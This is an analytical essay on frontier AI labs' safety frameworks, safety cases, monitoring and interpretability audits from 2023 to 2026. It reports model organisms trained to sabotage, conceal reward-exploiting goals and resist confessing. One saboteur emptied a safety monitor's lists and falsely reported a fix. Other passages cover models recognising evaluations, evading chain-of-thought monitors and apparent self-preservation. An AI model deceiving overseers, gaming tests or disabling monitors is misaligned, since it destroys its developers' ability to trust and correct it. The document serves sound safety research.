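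OpenAI set dates for automated research even though progress there also depends on experiments whose results are hard to predict. Capability is easier to measure, which probably explains some of the difference. But OpenAI has had a metric for monitorability since December 2025. It could publish the lowest score it would accept before training its next model, even if it doesn't know when it will find a better way to monitor models.

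## Capability thresholds and safety cases, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has not published a minimum score for monitorability, but it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each promise to have a matching safeguard in place once a model can do some dangerous thing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

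This conditional form avoids the trouble with calendar dates because the requirement takes effect when the ability appears, whether in 2026 or 2036. But a capability threshold measures danger, so crossing it is not in itself evidence about alignment.

Whether a framework tests alignment depends on what the company must show once a model reaches a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to do a junior AI researcher's job. The company could promise to protect the model from theft, to monitor everything the model does, or to show that its monitor catches 95% of the sabotage planted by an outside team. Only the third promise is an outcome goal, because the company could keep the first two even if the model were badly misaligned and the monitor useless.

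### What the thresholds trigger

The frameworks also cover misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The parts relevant to alignment deal with automated AI research and models that might act against their developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a category for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

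AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that a High level of self-improvement capability triggers only security controls. A company can secure a model against theft without knowing whether the model is aligned, so meeting this requirement provides no evidence about alignment. The review also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. This gap matters because OpenAI plans to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system would probably be at or near the Critical level.

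Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the first to include a section on misalignment, as Shah and Farquhar note. Version 2.0, from February 2025, defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to scheme. At level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought as a safeguard. At level 2, DeepMind cannot rule this out even with the monitoring, and it had no settled remedy.

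Level 2 therefore also tests the safeguard for level 1. If a model can do difficult tasks while hiding its reasoning from the monitor, the monitor has failed. DeepMind can test for this by experiment. This test is closer to an alignment milestone than anything in OpenAI's self-improvement category, though it can only show that a method has stopped working.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It already reviewed safety cases before external launches, and it began to review them before large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. Internal reviews matter because a model can sabotage research without being released.

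Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to make the most direct connection between automated research and alignment. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research (the AI R&D-4 threshold), Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6, which was a sensible precaution given this uncertainty.

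Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and changed the threshold. It has since revised the definition twice:

- In version 3.0 (February 2026), a model had to be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.
- In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic's models had to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI had to plausibly account for a doubling of the rate of progress.
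- In version 3.4 (July 2026), the doubling had to be relative to both the expected rate without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of doubling the growth rate. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, effective scale grows ninefold a year. At double that rate, two years' growth happens in one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

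Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether to count a case in which AI sped up research enormously but progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided not to count it, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend might continue. This case still matters for alignment, because if AI systems are doing most of the research, a misaligned one has many chances to sabotage it even if progress is steady.

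Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that their sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. It promises to describe such systems and its monitoring of them in regular Risk Reports. It expects to be able to make a "strong argument" that they will not commit such sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

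### Promises to pause

A threshold has little force if a company can cross it without the safeguard and carry on. All three companies addressed this in their first frameworks and later changed the wording.

| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards are not ready before the next level | 3.0 (2026): delay if clearly in the lead, or to match competitors that all have strong safety measures |
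| OpenAI | 2023: deploy only if the risk after safeguards is Medium or lower, and develop further only if it is High or lower | 2 (2025): deploy High-capability models once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and halt development at Critical until adequate safeguards have been specified |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (2024): put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, if safeguards are not ready | 2.0 (2025): the response plan *may* involve putting them on hold |

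Anthropic made the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's original commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors.

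Both commitments concern models that have reached the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

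Anthropic's reason was that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, but the two commitments leave out the case that matters most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. For that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing, a phrase it added in version 3.1. It can also decide that its evidence about competitors isn't clear enough for either commitment to apply. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders who saw Anthropic continue training could infer that it believed its safeguards were adequate. They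 can no longer infer this, because under the current policy Anthropic might believe its safeguards are inadequate and continue because of its rivals.

Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' AI. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report. These are useful process goals, but neither requires Anthropic to stop.

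OpenAI made a smaller allowance for competitors. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

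A critic can reasonably argue that the companies made their firmest promises when dangerous models were hypothetical, and qualified them as those models came closer. The companies can reply that they learned the thresholds were ambiguous and that a pause by one company might not help. Either explanation would lead to weaker wording, so the wording can't show which is right. A better indication is whether a company that drops a promise replaces it with another that it could fail to keep. Anthropic introduced a roadmap of safety goals in version 3.0, although it says these are "not hard commitments".

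OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level of its framework, in this case for hacking. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The threshold worked as a warning, since early evidence that Astra might meet it led to tighter restrictions, but it worked less well as a plan because OpenAI was still developing much of its response when it needed one.

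OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes part of that response. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". It also set up monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

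These deadlines are exact enough for an auditor to check. They measure how quickly people respond to an alert, but not how often the monitors fail to raise one when they should. The 30-minute rule would be much stronger if it also specified the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors must catch before the large run can resume.

Frameworks can be useful even if no company ever pauses. Shah and Farquhar say DeepMind's framework led the company to develop safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Installing them was complicated because they affected many parts of Google's systems. A company could get this planning benefit without making any progress on alignment.

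### From fixed tests to safety cases

Anthropic's early policy relied more on tests specified in advance, but the company gradually moved away from them. In October 2024 it stopped treating the ability to survive and replicate autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation. It also began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of results on prespecified tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

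There were practical reasons for this. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. It had also promised a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power crossed a threshold. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic could notice and report even this trivial failure because its promise was precise, which would be difficult with a promise to make a strong argument.

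Arguments of this kind are called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that they have a longer history in safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine evidence that no single test covers. For a safety case about sabotage, Anthropic suggests restricting what a model can access, monitoring its behaviour, showing that it cannot cause irreversible damage unnoticed, and gathering evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

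It is hard to decide what makes an argument strong enough. A company can fail a test however much it wants to pass, but if it wants to release a model, its own staff can usually write some argument in favour. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

One remedy is outside review. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must know how evaluations can mislead. They receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Version 3.1 required this review only if a model had crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report left out important information. The Trust has since gained the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Reviewers can criticise the safety case but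 cannot reject it, because the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

OpenAI has proposed giving more people the power to reject one. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described the procedure:

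1. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond.
2. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
3. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
4. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

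This explains what changes after a failure much better than OpenAI's earlier roadmaps did. The people with vetoes are still OpenAI employees, and each must decide how much evidence is enough. Over time, a record of vetoed runs and the reasons for each veto would show outsiders what standard the company applies in practice.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case for a weak model can rely on the model's weakness, since a model that cannot carry out sabotage doesn't have to be trustworthy. Anthropic expects its first arguments about sabotage to rely heavily on such limits in capability. A safety case for a stronger model will need an argument that the model would not do serious harm even though it could.

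Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge decides who has argued better. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, this should reward honesty even on questions that the judge could not answer alone. The safety case depends on four claims:

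1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Current research could refute any of them, or at least a particular developer's version of them.

**The agent is good at debate.** Training can reward a winning argument only if the agent tries it. A scheming agent might avoid certain arguments on purpose, so Buhl and colleagues require guarantees that it explores enough of them. Researchers could build a model organism that holds back in this way and test whether debate training brings out its full ability. If it doesn't, a high debate score would not show that the agent is debating as well as it can.

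Theoretical work has already raised a problem for the claim that good debaters are mostly honest. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but cannot find it. Shah and Farquhar call this an obfuscated argument and describe a partial solution, prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to locate the flaw. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

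Lakatos would call this a progressive repair if it also works in experiments with real models and human judges. DeepMind's oversight researchers now work mostly on debate experiments, but had not published them by July 2026. In a related study of fact-checking, giving people evidence found by an AI helped them a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. A debate judge who trusts an AI too much in the same way might reward a persuasive lie.

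Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent during deployment so that it stays honest as its work changes. A developer could test this by moving an agent to unfamiliar research tasks with known answers. If the agent became less honest and further training did not reverse the decline, that would count against the claim that honesty lasts.

**The setting tolerates errors.** Suppose an agent produces 10,000 results a month and reports 99.9% of them honestly. The other ten may do little harm if it would take hundreds of false results to mislead the company. But if a single false result in the safety test of the next model could mislead it, 99.9% is far too low. An outside team could insert ten false results where they would do the most damage and see whether the company reaches a dangerous conclusion.

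The four claims as stated have no numbers or deadlines, and Buhl and colleagues present the argument as a sketch with open research problems. It improves on most earlier agendas by identifying what has to be true for the plan to work. A developer could turn each claim into a milestone by choosing a test and a pass mark. Because the case needs all four claims, a clear failure on any one would be enough to reject it.

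### What evidence DeepMind asks for

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), a DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Rohin Shah and colleagues, also describes a plan to build towards safety cases. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly with amplified oversight, DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. The second is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway. Interpretability and other methods would support both.

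Shah and colleagues assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that AI capabilities will not suddenly leap far ahead as the resources put into them grow. This assumption allows tests on one generation of models to inform the next. A large unexplained jump in capability would count against it. But the paper is a research agenda and sets no dates for reaching its goals.

Shah and Farquhar reported in a July 2026 summary that the paper had been very useful for organising the team's work. The summary covers two years of research, but it too contains no dated targets. In June 2026, DeepMind published a separate roadmap for supervising its own AI agents.

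Shah and Farquhar explain why alignment is hard to evaluate, which is more useful here than a list of targets would have been. They write that a project on alignment evaluation is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". They consider it very tractable to have one AI search for bad behaviour in another (automated auditing), but are unsure whether this matters for the most severe risks. An evaluation that a deceptive model could not fool would be hugely important, but seems very intractable to build.

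Researchers need confirmed cases of deception to find out whether a detector works. DeepMind investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Without that investigation, researchers might have wrongly counted a detector as correct if it flagged the model for scheming.

If Shah and Farquhar are correct, a company that wants an alignment milestone soon will tend to choose a test that reveals little about whether a model is aligned. For example, it could set a date for completing an automated audit, but a pass would mean little if the model were good at hiding its goals. A company that insists on an important test may be unable to say when anyone will build it. This is a better reason than most for omitting dates, but it does not justify omitting pass marks for tests that companies already use to make decisions.

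DeepMind has had some success with approximate measures. Shah and Farquhar say that rough numbers for difficult concepts can let people make decisions that would otherwise need an expert. One of their measures, opaque serial depth, helps estimate how much of its reasoning a model of a given design still has to write out to solve hard problems. DeepMind could choose a depth above which it would no longer accept chain-of-thought monitoring as evidence in a safety case. Everyone would then know in advance when to treat one of the main sources of evidence as unreliable, though this wouldn't show that a model is aligned.

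### Proposals for mandatory safety bars

By late 2026, leading companies wanted governments to make some of these standards compulsory. Anthropic suggests in its policy that third parties should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national capability-based safety requirements.

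Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These measures would greatly improve the answers to two of the five questions: who judges, and what happens after a failure. They do not by themselves settle what counts as a failure, so evaluators and any official deciding whether to block a training run would still need a standard for alignment. The 90-day waiting period gives them time to look for problems, but without a test that can distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, a misaligned model would get through it just as easily.

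In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that applied only above that amount of computing power would therefore not cover them. Better measures of capability would help a regulator decide when to examine a model, but the regulator would also need a way to examine its alignment.

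*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI for a series of shared capability thresholds. At each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. One test of whether a model had reached a threshold would be its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text.

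The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI's existing monitorability metric would be a natural starting point, and an outside team could measure it. Agreeing on the passing score will probably be harder, because a demanding score might stop the companies whose support the proposal needs.

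## Anthropic's early plans and the interpretability goal for 2027

To examine a model's alignment, a regulator would need a method that a deceptive model could not fool. Since 2023 Anthropic has hoped to get one from interpretability, which is research into how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why. Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would turn out to be, so it described three scenarios:

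- **Optimistic:** existing methods, such as training from human feedback, are already largely sufficient.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is at least possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they must not build one.

Anthropic's plans depended on which scenario turned out to be real. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic said, its role would be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and to "sound the alarm". In a nearly pessimistic one, it might work towards halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Few roadmaps attach such large consequences to a finding, but Anthropic did not define the finding. It called the failure of safety techniques a key indicator of the pessimistic scenario, although techniques would also fail in an intermediate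 scenario until somebody invented better ones. Anthropic did not say how many failures, over how long, would distinguish the two scenarios.

Success is ambiguous too. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes even very hard tests could be aligned or could be pretending to be. Suppose an observer gives the optimistic scenario a 20% chance, the intermediate one 60% and the pessimistic one 20%. Suppose also that models would pass every behavioural test 90% of the time in either extreme scenario and 30% of the time in the intermediate one. If the models pass every test, each scenario then has a one-in-three chance. The pessimistic scenario has become more likely, and the observer still can't tell it from the optimistic one.

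Anthropic thought telling these two cases apart was "nearly impossible" with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called its work on reverse-engineering neural networks a "big, risky bet" and gave no dates for it. It expected to change its research plans often.

### Bowman's checklist and bumpers

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, published in September 2024, gave a more detailed list of goals. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, stressed that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment by the company. He sorted the goals into chapters by how capable Anthropic's best models are: not yet transformative, transformative but not dramatically superhuman, and broadly superhuman. The last chapter contains no goals, because he hoped the important work would be finished by then.

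Nearly every goal is therefore due at some level of capability. Far fewer have a pass mark.

| Goal | When it is due | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | Early transformative AI | Withstand all but the most sophisticated state attackers, and demonstrate this to third parties |
| Build evaluations for the next safety level | When models reach the level below | "Strong" evaluations |
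| Contain a model that is trying to cause harm | Early transformative AI | No serious harm, tested by experts using deliberately misaligned systems |
| Train models to be aligned | When AI can automate large parts of research | "Quite a good job" |
| Use interpretability in safety cases | Near-human-level autonomy | "Strong assurances" |
| Align substantially superhuman AI | Before such AI arrives | "Fully, perfectly solved", or a related goal that rules out catastrophic loss of control |

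A company can meet the security goal, which has the most definite standard, even if its model is badly misaligned. The final goal has the strictest standard but no test for whether it has been met. Bowman expected progress on containing harmful models to be easier to measure than progress on aligning them. This fits Shah and Farquhar's later complaint that work on alignment evaluation is usually either important or tractable, but not both.

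Bowman also proposed a test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If another company adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thought these risks were mostly nonsense, a well-written policy should still make the company behave safely, or at least fail in a visible and accountable way. The 2026 version would probably do badly on this test, because a sceptic could decide that the evidence about competitors was unclear and carry on, though the published Risk Reports would make that decision easier to see.

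The essay's first commenter wanted a clearer exit plan. The commenter worried that Bowman aimed to "perfectly solve alignment" without listing concrete research bets that people were already testing, and suspected that few plausible ones existed. They preferred building AI just capable and trustworthy enough to take over the work from human experts, then waiting several years before building anything much smarter.

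In 2025 Bowman offered a strategy that does without a perfect solution. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The bumpers are methods for detecting misalignment, such as interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring after release. A developer would use them like this:

1. Train the model, and audit it at several points with many methods.
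2. If an audit turns up a warning sign, look for the cause.
3. Go back far enough in the training to fix the cause, and try again.
4. Repeat until the warning signs stop. If the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, change plans and explain why alignment seems intractable.
5. Keep monitoring after release, and return to step 2 if new signs appear.

Step 4 gives the pessimistic scenario of 2023 a practical form, though Bowman didn't say how many failures would be enough. He hypothesizes that this process will probably finish after a "reasonably small number" of rounds, and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned. Anthropic could count the rounds, so the prediction about their number would be checkable if Bowman had set a maximum. It is harder to check whether the final model is aligned, because that model has, by definition, passed all the tests.

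The number of training rounds a developer needs is important evidence about whether the final model is aligned. Suppose aligned models always pass the audits and misaligned ones pass 1% of the time. If half of all rounds produce an aligned model, the developer will need about two rounds, and the model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one round in a hundred produces an aligned model, the developer will need about fifty, and that chance rises to about 50%. Bowman was concerned about a further problem, that repeated rounds would gradually select for models that evade the audits. He thought it plausible that a developer with excellent bumpers could safely go through thousands of rounds, but that a handful might be too many for a developer with two or three bumpers and bad luck.

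The plan also needs the bumpers to fail independently. Six independent methods that each miss 30% of misaligned models would together miss fewer than one in a thousand. But a model's ability to recognise audits might get it past several of them. Bowman therefore wanted researchers who know every bumper to try to train a misaligned model that could get past them all. Success would show that the bumpers are inadequate, but he counted failure as only indirect evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

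### What the 2027 goal would have to mean

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". He feared that this might be too late, because he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

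The goal specifies a method, a result and a year, which is more than most roadmaps do. But a reader cannot judge whether it has been met without deciding what several of its words mean.

Amodei wanted an eventual "brain scan" to find problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into breaking its rules. Nobody can calculate what share of a real model's problems a tool finds, because nobody knows how many it missed. Researchers can plant problems in a model and count how many the tool finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

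**Most.** A tool might detect nine harmless quirks out of ten and miss the tenth, which is sabotage. Some problems have to be compulsory.

To detect flaws **reliably**, a tool has to find them consistently across repeated attempts and in models trained in different ways. It also must not report flaws in models that have none.

Auditors can find many problems by talking to a model. The 2027 interpretability goal therefore means little unless tools for examining the model's internals help auditors find problems they would miss in conversation.

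Even "by 2027" could refer to the start or the end of the year. One precise version, with numbers invented purely as an illustration, might be:

> By December 31, 2027, an outside laboratory will choose ten problems, plant each of them in four models using a different training method each time, and mix these forty models with twenty clean ones. Anthropic's auditors will have one week to examine the models, with full access to their internals but no access to the training data. A problem counts as reliably detected if the auditors correctly describe it in at least three of its four models. To pass, they must reliably detect at least seven of the ten problems, including deception, sabotage and power-seeking, and raise false alarms on no more than two clean models. They must also find the planted problem in at least eight more models than a second team with equal skill and time but no access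 to the internals.

If the auditors failed, Anthropic could agree not to cite a clean interpretability audit as evidence of safety until they passed a new test.

The test would also need a rule against training models on its results. Amodei compared interpretability to a hidden exam, whose results are informative because they do not affect the model's training. If a developer trains a model to score well on the interpretability tools, or uses them too often while adjusting its training, they stop being an independent check. OpenAI found the same danger with models' written reasoning.

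### Searching for planted flaws

Anthropic had already run a small version of such a test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three identified it.

Several methods proved useful. Some used the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's internal activity. Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

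This was encouraging, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The study also involved only one hidden objective. Marks and colleagues could not repeat it with the same people because they now knew the answer.

Anthropic's next step was to replace the people with AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used the audited model while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on unfamiliar models.

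*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test of a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Bowman had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. In one transcript, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious behaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

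The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others, and Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test was easy. It also relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it supports Bowman's bumpers more than it supports Amodei's goal.

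The most relevant test for the 2027 goal came a few weeks later. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The training against confession was necessary because models in one group admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests before it. The more effective method reduced this to about 2%.

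An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied openings for raw text, which the target continues | 58.0% |
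| Another model writes varied prompts that get the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied first words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. On average, five interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the two groups trained more effectively against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

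The averages hide some successes. One of the easier models was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded 15 times each.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the investigator. When applied to the model that faked programming solutions, sparse autoencoders picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A stronger investigator might have followed the clue, so some of these failures may be due to Haiku 4.5 rather than the tools. The cause matters little for Amodei's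 goal, because a problem remains undetected until someone reaches the right conclusion.

### DeepMind changes course

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve a basic difficulty. Researchers had hoped that each neuron in a network would stand for one concept, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated ones, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. Write x for the list of numbers that describes a model's activity at one moment. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from those features. In a common version, training minimises

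‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where no feature can be negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

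Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt x with a given number of features. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls relying on this measure a significant tactical error. Perfect accuracy seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how accurate the autoencoders had to be before the features became useful. The team could therefore improve its score for months without learning whether the method worked.

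The team learned much more from practical tasks. If the features matched meaningful concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should have stayed accurate on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from a model also gave poor results. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team decided that these discoveries did not justify the effort going into the method and made it a lower priority.

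The team also gave up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. If success on the task wouldn't convince the team that it had made real progress, it looks for another task. This is close to requiring high diagnostic value. The team also tries the simplest methods first and limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks.

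Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but mainly because it was good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the measured rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple adjustment had worked better than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders.

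DeepMind's team had not published a pass mark or a deadline for sparse autoencoders, so outsiders could not have said in advance when it should stop. But it made a prediction that could fail, tested it against simpler methods, and changed its research when the prediction failed. MIRI also abandoned a disappointing project in 2020, but outsiders never learned which expectations the project had missed. The case against complete reverse-engineering is less direct because it rests on slow progress rather than a failed test. DeepMind's team acknowledged that more time and investment might still make it work.

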